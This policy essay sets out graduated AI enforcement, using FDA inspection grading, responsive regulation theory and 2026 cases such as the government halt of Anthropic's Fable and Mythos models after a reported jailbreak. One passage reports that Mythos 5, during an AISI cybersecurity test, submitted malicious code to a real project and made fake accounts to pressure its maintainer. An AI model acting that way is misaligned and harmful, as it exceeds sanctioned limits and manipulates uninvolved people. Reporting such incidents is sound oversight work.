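# Graduated enforcement for AI oversight findings: lessons from FDA inspections and responsive regulation

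## What an oversight finding is and why responses are graded

Under graduated enforcement, a regulator answers most faults with mild measures and keeps severe ones for faults that are grave, that recur or that the firm fails to fix. Many agencies that inspect factories, aircraft or food work this way, including the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The approach is newer to artificial intelligence, where a small number of companies build the most capable models. Outside examiners, including government testers, independent evaluators, auditors and sometimes researchers at other technology firms, check those models and the companies' safety practices. When one of them reports a fault, a regulator can do nothing, write a letter, impose a fine, restrict the product or stop it. A response that is too weak leaves the public at risk, and the choice of response can also affect whether the next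 company that discovers a fault reports it.

On June 12, 2026, the US government went from privately asking Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw a model to issuing an order that led the company to shut down two. Anthropic had released both on June 9 as versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. On June 11 Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had "jailbroken" Fable, meaning they had got around its safeguards. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official described hours of talks on June 12 that failed to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and a source at the company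 described a 1 p.m. call giving it 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials first let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos, and had lifted the controls on both models by June 30.

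Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether the order to suspend access to Fable 5 was proportionate to the fault. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. The company's later tests, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), supported this objection. Several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the one piece of exploit code in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared that report, told Axios that the government's reaction was far out of line with the report's contents. A person familiar with official thinking said that Anthropic had dismissed the report as an isolated case, and that the halt would never have happened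 if the company had fixed the fault or paused access. A regulator that grades its responses has to judge separately how dangerous the fault was, which was Anthropic's argument, and how the company behaved on hearing of it, which was its critics' complaint.

### Findings, sanctions and halts

An oversight finding is a documented conclusion by an inspector, auditor, evaluator or regulator that a developer's conduct or system falls short of a requirement. The documentation lets a regulator show later what the firm knew and when. The requirement can come from a statute, a technical standard or the developer's own published commitments, but in AI there is often no such requirement. Amazon's researchers documented the Fable bypass well enough for others to test it, but there was no common measure of how serious a jailbreak is, and Anthropic pointed out afterwards that governments have no agreed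 standard for when to act on one. The June order did not supply a standard either. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) noted that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis, which left other developers to guess what might prompt another.

Severity means how much harm a finding could lead to and how likely that harm is, regardless of the firm's record or attitude. The Fable jailbreak was equally severe whether Anthropic answered the government promptly or dismissively. The firm's attitude may still be a separate reason for a different response, but a regulator that counts it as part of severity will find it hard to explain why it treated two companies with the same fault differently.

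A sanction is a burden or restriction that a regulator imposes because of a finding. A private letter asking for a correction is a response but hardly a sanction. A published letter comes closer, since customers and investors can read it. Steps that a company takes voluntarily are not sanctions. For example, Anthropic was correcting its own practice when it paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model learns from rewards) for several weeks, as *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes. Escalation is the move to a more severe response because a finding is serious, repeated, or uncorrected.

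The most severe response this report considers is a deployment halt, an order or agreement that fully or partly stops an AI system from being released or offered further. The June order was formally a partial halt, since it still allowed American citizens to use both models, but in effect it was total. Anthropic's pause in training was not a deployment halt, because it concerned unreleased models that were still being trained.

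### Findings, incidents and violations

An incident is an event, and findings come from the later inquiry into its causes. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident during its own cybersecurity evaluations. Models took unsanctioned actions against real people who had no part in the tests (AISI, 2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed. AISI published an account of the events and tightened the isolation and monitoring of its tests. In October it published a separate inquiry into how failures in the model's alignment, meaning its reliability in acting as people intend and within the limits they set, had contributed. One incident can yield several findings, and they may concern different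 parties. Here the tester's containment had been too weak, and the developer's model had also behaved badly.

A finding can also exist with no known incident behind it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors converse with Anthropic's models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had that access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find suspect conversations later without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic then had another model screen every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all of them from the company's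 own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the other 62 and a sample of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A regulator that waited for an incident would have had nothing to act on, even though the safeguard had failed for eleven months.

A violation is a legal conclusion that a firm broke a binding rule. Evaluators and government testers can supply the evidence, but only a regulator or a court can reach that conclusion. Many findings never lead to one. The firm may correct the fault before anyone rules on it, or the requirement may be a promise that no law enforces.

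### Who produces findings about AI developers

Each source of findings sees a different part of a company, and each has its own limits on what it can publish.

The developers see the most. Anthropic itself disclosed the filter gap in its August 2026 risk report, which sets out how dangerous the company believes its models to be and why. In the same report, Anthropic corrected its February assessment, which had rated the risk from its models "very low" while the gap was open. It now judged that the rating should have been "low", and added that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed. The episode is good evidence that a company can find and publish its own faults. It is also evidence of how long that can take, since the February report had not considered the contractor platforms at all.

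Outside evaluators are more independent but have less access. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, has twice reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about the risk that models will automate AI research. For the February report, METR (2026) published an original review and an updated one, which anticipated changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. In that case, a finding was leading to a correction without a regulator. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Evaluators can't always publish the evidence behind such conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed in its *Independent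 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. A regulator would need to see such evidence before escalating on the basis of the finding.

Government testers also test the models, often before release. Besides AISI, the main one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department. Its researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the June repair and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Findings also come from researchers at other companies, as they did from Amazon's in June, and Anthropic has since opened a channel for security researchers to submit jailbreaks for review.

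An auditor examines a company against set criteria and gives a formal opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that in other industries, shared professional standards make findings comparable across very different companies, but audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. A clean opinion therefore does little to rule out deliberate deception unless the auditor had unusually deep access. Audits have been used cautiously. In August, The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, could now demand an outside audit of the risk reports and had not asked for one.

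Incident reports come last, after something has gone wrong, and they tend to be incomplete. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed three security incidents, and in August members of Congress led by Representative Greg Casar wrote to ask for more information. A follow-up letter from Casar's office listed questions he thought the company had not fully answered, such as which models and what period the runs covered and whether there were other incidents.

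### Two errors

Responding severely to every fault gives firms a reason to hide their faults. If a developer reports a problem that no outsider has noticed, the regulator imposes a sanction that costs the company *s*. If it keeps quiet, there is a probability *p* that the regulator finds out anyway and imposes a larger or equal sanction *S*. If the company considers only sanctions, reporting has the lower expected loss only when *s* is less than *p* × *S*. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the sanction for a concealed fault has to be more than ten times the sanction for a reported one. A regulator that halts deployment whenever it learns of a fault makes *s* and *S* equal, so the company expects to lose less by keeping quiet unless discovery is certain. In the filter gap, *p* was low because the setting that disabled the safeguard also disabled the logs, so an outsider would have had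 little chance of noticing.

Responding mildly to every fault, on the other hand, makes the rules optional. If the regulator only ever sends letters, and complying with a rule costs more than the expected cost of ignoring it, a firm that complies bears a cost that its competitors avoid. Casar's correspondence is a small example, though members of Congress are not a regulator. Their request had no sanction behind it, and the reply left out some of what they most wanted to know.

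Besides this arithmetic, real companies weigh their reputation, their staff's opinion and their fear of causing harm. For example, the June halt did not stop Anthropic, the company it affected, from sharing information. Anthropic afterwards promised the government earlier access to its models and quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and in August it published the filter gap. But it is one company, and Bove noted that it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reasons to avoid open hostility with the administration. We cannot know how many minor jailbreaks researchers elsewhere have since kept to themselves.

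Overreaction does further harm when firms cannot tell what they did to deserve it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some observers saw the order as another punishment in a long quarrel between the administration and Anthropic over military use of its models. A firm that believes this has little reason to repair its safeguards faster next time, since it does not think the safeguards prompted the order.

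Both errors have a counterpart in the design of regulation as a whole. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed either a supervisory authority that could identify and sanction non-compliance or a system of licences, and warned against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly. They also observed that developers have options between unrestricted release and no release, such as release with added safeguards. Regulators have intermediate options too. Responsive regulation, the theory that regulators should begin with persuasion and escalate according to how the firm responds, is the best-known account of how to use them.

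### Why the FDA is a useful comparison

AI regulators have a handful of cases to learn from, while the FDA has decades of them. Congress gave the agency power to inspect factories in 1938, and its investigators have since inspected the makers of drugs and medical devices, often visiting the same factory many times. They leave a written list of observations with the firm's management, and the agency later grades the inspection on a three-step scale from no action to official action. This procedure separates what an investigator saw from what the agency concludes in law, and it gives officials a regular opportunity to choose a response between doing nothing and closing the factory.

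The FDA also publishes many of its grades and warning letters, so outsiders can check how often a fault recurs and how long a firm took to fix it. The agency can back its milder measures with the threat of stopping sales, either by blocking imports from a foreign factory or by asking a court to shut down a domestic production line. The comparison suits some AI findings better than others. Anthropic's filter gap closely resembles a factory fault, because a documented control was not running and the records that would have revealed this were missing. Jailbreaks have no close equivalent, because drug makers seldom have to sell a product that withstands thousands of people trying to break it. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet build a model that withstands all such attempts.

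## Responsive regulation and the enforcement pyramid

Most regulators believed that gentle persuasion gets companies to obey rules, while most academics who studied regulation thought that only tough sanctions do. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) thought it more useful to ask when each method works. Their book, *Responsive Regulation*, proposes that a regulator begin with persuasion, punish firms that exploit it, and return to persuasion once they reform. On this view, the response to a fault depends mostly on what the firm does about it. In the dispute over Fable 5, the theory gives more weight to the critics' complaint about Anthropic's conduct than to Anthropic's argument that the fault was small.

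### The shape of the pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite drew the regulator's possible responses as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, because most enforcement should happen there. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then moves in turn to civil fines, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or suspension of the firm's licence, and finally permanent loss of the licence. They offered these layers as an example that might suit nursing homes or workplace safety, but not banking. Their main point was that a regulator should have many layers to choose from.

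A regulator with only one drastic power is weak because it can seldom use it. If an agency's only sanction against a television station is to take it off the air, it will hardly ever act, and the station's owners know this. Ayres and Braithwaite illustrated the problem with five offences of rising seriousness and a law that provides only two penalties, which the public thinks right for the third and fourth offences. The two mildest offences go unpunished because both penalties are too harsh for them, while a bold enough firm may profit from the worst offence because both are too lenient. Adding penalties at the missing levels closes both gaps. From outside, the jump from request to order on June 12 looked much like a case of missing levels.

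Having many layers also removes a firm's reason to stall. If enforcement is a negotiation, a firm that expects to comply eventually can still gain by holding out, because it postpones the expense and may bargain it down. Delay no longer benefits the firm if each refusal brings a heavier response and more frequent inspections.

Ayres and Braithwaite added a second pyramid for whole industries. At its base, firms regulate themselves. One layer up, firms write their own rules, which the state ratifies and then enforces if the firms fail to. The top two layers are ordinary government rules, first with discretionary punishment and then with mandatory punishment. An industry that fears the next layer has a reason to discipline its own members, and trade associations can put pressure on a firm whose behaviour threatens the whole industry's freedom.

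### Why persuasion comes first

Firms have mixed motives. In interviews and visits to drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes, Braithwaite and several colleagues found managers who did expensive things for residents or workers even though they faced almost no legal risk for not doing them. Some nursing homes met a minimum standard of care and then sought as much profit as possible. Others, many of them church homes, gave the best care they could afford. Motives could also shift within one person. One administrator cried when inspectors criticised her home, and over three days Braithwaite saw her act by turns as a carer, a dictator and a businesswoman. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that this fieldwork could not show how common each motive is. *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics* (Braithwaite, 2005) also cites a study by Paternoster and Simpson of MBA students' intentions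 to commit four kinds of corporate crime. Where students held personal moral codes, these predicted compliance better than the threat of sanctions did, though threats mattered too. Students' stated intentions are weaker evidence than managers' actual behaviour.

Punishing first destroys the goodwill of people who meant to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine an honest taxpayer who has misread a rule. If the auditor treats the taxpayer as a cheat, the taxpayer will fight, whereas an auditor who assumes an honest mistake will more likely get an apology and the unpaid tax. Punishment also takes more resources, since a mining inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than in mines. It also cuts off information. Braithwaite often saw mine safety directors and directors of nursing take an inspector aside to point out a fault that head office had refused to pay for, but inspectors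 who arrived like police officers learned little. This loss would matter a lot in AI oversight, because developers hold most of the evidence. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite more than 50 psychological studies of how rewards, surveillance and deadlines can weaken people's own motivation. But much of that research was on children and college students, and a company with a legal department may react differently.

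A regulator that relies on persuasion without a credible threat of punishment invites exploitation. Chester Bowles, who worked in the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably comply, but only if there was a credible threat to punish the dishonest 5%. These figures are an administrator's impression, but they suggest a reason to punish a small minority even when most firms are willing to obey.

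If firms differ in these ways, no single method suits all of them, and a regulator usually cannot tell in advance which kind of firm it is dealing with. It can find out by trying persuasion and watching the response. The regulator loses little by this approach if the firm means well, and a dishonest firm reveals itself by cheating. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore conclude that the regulator should persuade first and escalate when the firm does not cooperate. This argument holds only if the regulator can see whether the firm has complied and the harm the firm can do in the meantime is tolerable.

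### The repeated game

Scholz (1984) had already reached the same policy without assuming any goodwill. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* treats enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The firm chooses whether to comply or evade, and the regulator chooses whether to enforce flexibly or insist on every rule. Under tit for tat, the regulator is flexible in the first round and then copies the firm's previous move in each later round.

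Suppose that in each round the firm gets 5 points if it evades while the regulator is flexible, 3 if it complies and the regulator is flexible, 1 if it evades and the regulator is strict, and 0 if it complies and the regulator is strict. Let *w* be the weight the firm gives the next round relative to this one, which combines financial discounting with the chance that there will be another round. If *w* is 0.8, a point in the next round is worth 0.8 today and a point in the round after that is worth 0.64.

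A firm that always complies with a tit-for-tat regulator gets 3 in every round:

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*)

A firm that always evades gets 5 once. The regulator is strict from then on, so the firm gets 1 in every later round:

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*)

Multiplying both totals by (1 − *w*) shows that complying beats constant evasion when 3 > 5(1 − *w*) + *w* = 5 − 4*w*, which means *w* must be above one half.

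A cleverer firm could evade in one round and comply in the next, over and over. Against tit for tat it would get 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on:

5 + 5*w*² + 5*w*⁴ + … = 5 / (1 − *w*²)

Multiplying by (1 − *w*²) shows that complying is better than alternating when 3(1 + *w*) is greater than 5, which means *w* is above two thirds. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had already shown that if neither constant evasion nor alternation beats steady cooperation against tit for tat, no other strategy does. The threshold is therefore two thirds, as the totals for several weights show.

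| Weight on the next round | Always comply | Always evade | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 2/3 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 13.9 |

Scholz also considered a firm that has already evaded and now faces a strict regulator. If the firm complies, it gets 0 in this round and 3 in each later one, worth 3*w* / (1 − *w*). If it keeps evading, it gets 1 in every round, worth 1 / (1 − *w*). Complying is better when *w* is above one third, so any firm patient enough to cooperate in the first place is patient enough to return to compliance. This result depends on the regulator forgiving the firm, because if the regulator stayed strict forever, the firm would get 0 per round for complying and 1 for evading, and would have no reason to reform.

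In Scholz's example, a firm's yearly costs were $1 million if it evaded a flexible regulator, $2 million if both cooperated, $3 million in a legal battle and $4 million if it complied with a regulator that was strict anyway. These figures put the threshold for *w* at 0.5. Scholz took a typical company's cost of capital to be about 20% a year, which gives a *w* of about 0.8, so most firms would cooperate. The figures were partly invented, but Scholz based them on two real pollution cases in California. In one, a firm and its regulator agreed on a production change that cut emissions more than the legally required equipment would have, at much lower cost. In the other, after years of litigation, the firm installed the smallest legal device and ran it badly.

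The weight on the future falls when a firm is close to bankruptcy or expects the rules to change. It also falls when the regulator is slow to find out what the firm has done, which Scholz represented by longer rounds. If discovering evasion takes two years instead of one, a *w* of 0.8 becomes 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The firm in Scholz's money example would still cooperate, but a firm with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 would do better by alternating, because its *w* would now be just below two thirds. Slow discovery is a realistic problem for AI, as Anthropic's eleven-month filter gap showed.

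Regulators can also make cooperation easier. In another of Scholz's examples, firms needed a weight of 0.67 to cooperate, but the threshold fell to 0.23 when a flexible regulator let them meet its goals by methods that cost 10% less. Raising every penalty by the same amount did not change the threshold, which depended on how much less a cooperative firm would pay than an uncooperative one. Scholz also warned that an agency can undermine cooperation by raising its demands each time firms cooperate, which gives them a reason to resist together.

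Frequent contact also helps, because it shortens the rounds. Scholz quoted estimates that the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, while the FDA division responsible for food processing and storage had one for every 77. An AI regulator with only a few developers to watch could contact all of them regularly, though this also raises the risk of capture.

### The severe sanction in reserve

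The severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid are there mainly to make persuasion work at the base. Ayres and Braithwaite claimed that the more severe the final sanction, the more a regulator can settle by persuasion and the less often it will need to punish. They called such a regulator a "benign big gun". The idea came partly from a study of 96 Australian agencies. One group had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or refusing to let a costly new drug onto the market, but hardly ever used them or prosecuted anyone. Ayres and Braithwaite admitted that the data could not show how well the agencies achieved their goals. An agency might also leave its powers unused because it is timid or too friendly with the industry. Scholz's arithmetic supports Ayres and Braithwaite's claim only in part, since a harsher maximum sanction helps only if it widens the gap between how cooperative and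 uncooperative firms fare.

The threat should also stay in the background. A manager who hears about licence revocation at every visit will think about defence instead of safety. Ayres and Braithwaite thought OSHA did the opposite. Its inspectors imposed many small fines but had no serious sanction to escalate to, so they lost firms' goodwill without frightening them.

Whether a threat works depends on what firms believe about it. Keith Hawkins, who studied British water pollution inspectors, found that they worked hard to preserve the impression that refusing to comply would inevitably lead to something unpleasant, although the fines courts imposed were tiny. A single determined firm with good lawyers could have shown how weak the threat was. Using a sanction occasionally helps to keep the threat believable. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that fining one plant greatly strengthened the regulator's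 credibility with all the plants in its jurisdiction, and that the others responded nearly as strongly as the fined plant. A regulator can therefore influence many firms by punishing one, provided that the others can see what the penalty was for. The June order against Anthropic did not meet that condition because it was not published.

The top of the pyramid can also be too severe. Braithwaite (2014), in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, concluded that violence at the top can be counterproductive, and qualified the claim that a tough peak drives regulation down to persuasion. Company regulation rarely involves violence, but the argument shows that Braithwaite did not think a harsher peak was always better.

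Once a firm repairs the fault, the regulator should step back down. In the 2005 paper Braithwaite wrote that reform must bring a reward just as surely as a refusal to reform brings punishment. Fairness is a reason for this, in addition to the reason from the game. Suppose an inspector imposes no penalty for a first offence but explains that the next one will shut the production line, and the manager agrees that this is reasonable. The manager is then more likely to accept a later shutdown. Ayres and Braithwaite also considered a vindictive strategy, which answers each offence with several punishments. They rejected it because a state that keeps punishing people who now obey the law will lose their respect. A regulator that forgives a firm can still keep its record and raise later penalties with the number of offences.

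### Objections and replies

In *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), Robert Baldwin and Julia Black objected that regulators should respond to how a firm thinks, the institutions around the regulator and whether the whole regime is working, as well as to whether the firm complies. Ayres and Braithwaite had already written in 1992 that regulators should respond to an industry's structure and to firms' differing motives. In *Responsive Excellence* (2015), Braithwaite extended this to the regulator's entire environment. This largely concedes Baldwin and Black's objection, but it makes the theory harder to use, because an official who must respond to everything gets less guidance about the next step than one who follows the pyramid.

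Peter Mascini's critique (2013) examined why the pyramid became so influential and what drawbacks came with that influence. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020) attributes the book's success to its offer of a synthesis to both sides of the old argument. The drawing is also simple, which can make a loose guide look like a fixed procedure. Braithwaite has tried to correct this. *The Essence of Responsive Regulation, Fasken Lecture* (Braithwaite, 2011) restated the theory with collaboration at its centre and presented most regulation as a chance to help firms become more capable. Braithwaite's web summary of the theory, *Responsive regulation*, describes flexible listening as more fundamental than the pyramid. A post from IIRP, an institute for restorative practices, draws heavily on the 2011 article and explains what such listening involves. The listener asks open questions,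 summarises the commitments that the other person has chosen to make, and does not argue with resistance. An inspector who worked this way would ask a manager how to fix a fault before telling her how. Persuasion of this kind takes more time and skill than sending a polite letter.

Sanctions also do little for a firm that already complies. *When to Punish, When to Persuade and When to Reward* (Kolieb, 2015) proposes a "regulatory diamond" that adds rewards to persuasion and punishment, so that regulators can encourage firms to do more than the law requires. Braithwaite and others had already developed a similar "pyramid of supports", in which the regulator looks for what leading firms do well, helps them go further, and then pulls slower firms up towards their standard. The two ideas are close enough that Kolieb's objection is better read as an extension of responsive regulation than as a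 refutation.

A more serious problem is that little direct evidence supports the theory as a whole. Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker's 2009 test on Australian firms gave it only weak support. Braithwaite's web page lists supporting studies, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence and more than 100 working papers on taxation, many of which rely on qualitative evaluation. *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas* (Ivec and Braithwaite, 2015) surveys regulators that apply the theory. Widespread use shows that officials find it practical, but not that it improves their results.

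Responsive regulation is hard to test partly because it is a claim about the order in which a regulator uses its strategies. *Street-Level Meta-Strategies* (Braithwaite, 2021) describes it as moving among strategies instead of choosing a best one, so a study that compares fines with persuasion does not test it. Such comparisons can also mislead, because if regulators keep harsh penalties for the worst firms, those firms will tend to have bad records even where the penalties helped. A fair test would compare similar firms under regulators that escalate and regulators that do not, and follow them long enough to see some of them climb the pyramid and come down again. Until there are more such tests, the evidence is better for parts of the theory, such as mixed motives and the wider effect of a single fine, than for the full sequence.

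### When the first finding could be catastrophic

The presumption in favour of persuasion is hardest to defend when a first finding reveals a risk of catastrophic and irreversible harm. For example, an evaluator might discover that a model already on sale, whose developer has a clean record and cooperates fully with the regulator, will reliably help any user cause mass deaths. The developer's record and attitude would both favour starting at the base of the pyramid, but the possible harm would make a slow start dangerous.

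In the 2005 paper, Braithwaite considers a similar case, a nuclear plant whose operators flout their safety obligations and put thousands of lives at risk. Even there, he keeps the presumption that the regulator should start with dialogue, and allows officials to override it only for compelling reasons, which he does not define. He also rejects deciding in advance that some kinds of offence belong at the base of the pyramid and others at the peak.

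Ayres and Braithwaite, who set out the pyramid in 1992, never said outright that a regulator may skip steps, though several passages come close. Some firms respond to neither duty nor money, and for these the regulator needs the power to take away a licence. But such firms are rare and hard to identify beforehand, so Ayres and Braithwaite thought that trying persuasion first might still be best. They accepted that persuasion will fail with a purely profit-seeking firm that the regulator meets only once, and that the state can afford automatic punishment only for the most serious offences. If an offence is so profitable that no penalty would deter it, they thought the regulator should instead make the firm unable to offend. They also warned against using a fly swatter to stop a charging bull. Most of these exceptions depend on the firm's motives or gains, and none squarely covers a cooperative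 firm whose honest mistake could kill many people.

A tit-for-tat regulator accepts that a firm may exploit it once, because it can retaliate in the next round and recover. In Scholz's pollution example, one such round cut emissions by 50 tons, when cooperation would have cut them by 100. A catastrophe may leave no later round in which to recover. Let *c* be the chance that the harm happens while the regulator is still persuading, *H* the size of the harm, and *K* the loss from an immediate halt, including any goodwill it destroys. A regulator that counts only these should order a halt before trying persuasion whenever *c* × *H* is greater than *K*, so a large enough *H* justifies a halt even when *c* is small. A firm's attitude affects this only if cooperation shortens the dangerous period, and even an eager firm needs time to repair a complicated fault.

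The regulator can halt a system and still rely on persuasion, because a halt need not be a punishment. In Braithwaite's later version of the pyramid, measures that remove a firm's ability to do harm come after deterrence has failed, often because the managers are not competent to comply. When the harm could be catastrophic, the regulator can restrict the system first and still treat the developer as a responsible partner on everything else, including what caused the fault, how to repair it and when the model can return. The developer will lose money, but it has less reason to feel accused if the regulator explains that it ordered the halt because of the danger, not the developer's conduct.

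The presumption also fixes the order of the steps but sets no minimum time for each. Dialogue can last an hour if the regulator has a halt ready to impose, and the talks on June 12 lasted less than a day. That case shows how easily officials could abuse a broad emergency exception, since Anthropic's later tests suggest that the halt could prevent much less harm than the one in the imagined case. If officials may skip steps whenever they are alarmed, the presumption will give way when it is most needed. An override for catastrophic risk therefore needs a severity standard that officials set before a finding arrives, and Braithwaite's pyramid does not supply one.

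## How the FDA grades factory inspections and chooses a response

The FDA has a loose written rule for skipping the mild steps. Under its *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024), officials can go straight to enforcement, without a warning, when a violation presents a reasonable possibility of injury or death. They decide in two stages, first grading the factory's compliance after an inspection and then choosing what to do about the firm. A bad grade makes a sanction more likely but does not guarantee one.

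### From the opening to the grade

An FDA investigator opens an inspection by showing credentials and handing the firm a Form 482 notice. *Inspections Yield Valuable Results, Regardless of Classification*, which Rogers wrote as the agency's associate commissioner for regulatory affairs, lists four types of inspection. Surveillance inspections periodically check manufacturing practice. Follow-up inspections test whether a firm has corrected earlier violations. For-cause inspections follow complaints, recalls or outbreaks of illness, and application-based inspections check a factory before the agency approves a product. The FDA chooses surveillance sites with a risk model, so a surveillance visit does not mean that anyone suspects a problem.

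The investigator checks whether the factory follows current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), the rules on how medical products must be made. FDA (2017) instructions divide a drug factory into six systems: quality, facilities and equipment, materials, production, packaging and labelling, and laboratory control. Investigators need not cover all six on every visit, but if an abbreviated inspection leads to a warning letter, the follow-up should be a full inspection, which covers more systems. If investigators see a possible imminent health hazard, they can consult headquarters during the visit and end it early so that the agency can act.

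At the end of an inspection, the investigator discusses any concerns with management and may leave a written list of observations on Form 483. These observations are oversight findings but not yet violations, because the FDA has not decided whether the firm broke the law. A reply is voluntary, and the firm generally has 15 business days to send one, according to the FDA's *Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance*.

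A firm that replies promptly may avoid a warning letter. Officials should generally not send one if the firm has already made adequate corrections. If it has only begun or promised them, officials consider its record, whether it already knew of the fault, how risky the product is, whether the plan covers related products and factories, and whether the firm has sent documents and kept to its own timetable. If they decide against a warning letter, the manual advises them to write to the firm anyway to record that the agency is relying on its commitments. That letter can also state that the agency may act without further notice if it finds the fault uncorrected. This is close to the strategy Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, since the regulator forgives the firm while keeping a record.

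The investigator writes a detailed inspection report with supporting evidence. Compliance staff read it together with the Form 483 and the firm's reply, and weigh technical standards, the kind of drugs the factory makes and the possible harm to patients. They then choose one of three grades. "No action indicated" (NAI) means the factory is in an acceptable state. "Voluntary action indicated" (VAI) means the inspection found objectionable conditions that the firm can correct without agency action. "Official action indicated" (OAI) means the factory's compliance is unacceptable and staff recommend regulatory action.

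For a drug factory, one system out of control is enough for an initial OAI grade. Many of the FDA's examples are patterns, such as repeated failures to investigate discrepancies or keep complete batch records, but some do not require a pattern, such as releasing materials that fail their specifications or never validating a production process (validation means showing that the process reliably makes what it should). The agency can mark a case as "potential OAI" while it waits for the firm's reply, then settle on any of the three grades.

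In October 2024 the FDA moved VAI decisions from its district offices to the drug centre's Office of Compliance, which already decided OAI cases. Central staff can apply one standard, but they still depend on what each investigator chose to write down. The agency aims to grade drug inspections within 90 days. The FDA's *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports 970 grading letters in 2025, 96% of which met the target. The FDA generally posts the grade online. A firm graded NAI or VAI also receives the inspection report, but according to *OAI Classifications for Drug, Device Facilities Decline Sharply Over Last 5 Years* (Brennan, 2020), a firm graded OAI must wait until the agency has acted or closed the matter.

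The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* gives the grades for 1,309 drug inspections in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025. Of these, 22% were NAI, 60% VAI and 18% OAI. Foreign partner agencies carried out 61 of the inspections. The 82% graded NAI or VAI, the acceptable grades, is well below the "more than 90%" on the agency's undated web page about drug inspections, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. *Somewhere in Time* (Claud and Schwartz, 2025) reports that 93% of all the drug factories on the FDA's list had NAI or VAI as their latest grade in fiscal 2024. That measure counts every factory once, however long ago it was last inspected. A single year's inspections will have worse grades than that if the agency visits riskier factories more often.

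Grades also depend on how the agency inspects. In fiscal 2025, 21.6% of inspections in the United States were graded OAI, compared with 8.0% in China. Chinese factories may have been better run, or advance notice may have helped them. A government auditor told Congress in 2019 that the FDA routinely gave foreign drug makers significant notice of inspections but did not announce many domestic ones. An AI regulator that schedules its visits weeks ahead should therefore be cautious about good grades.

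### How device inspections differ

The FDA's rules for inspecting medical device makers changed on February 2, 2026. Mullen and Baumhardt (2026), in *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR*, explain that investigators now start with the firm's own file on its products' risks and use those risks to choose what to examine. They cover six areas of the quality system, up from four. In a routine inspection they must check at least one element in each area, but a first ("baseline") inspection, or one before approval of a high-risk device, covers every element that applies.

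The change also opened firms' internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews to FDA investigators, who had not previously reviewed them. The FDA says in its *Quality Management System Regulation Frequently Asked Questions* that it did this because manufacturers already have to give these documents to other regulators. Mullen and Baumhardt wonder whether companies will now put less detail in their audits. If an AI regulator read developers' internal risk assessments, engineers might likewise leave out the doubts that make those assessments useful.

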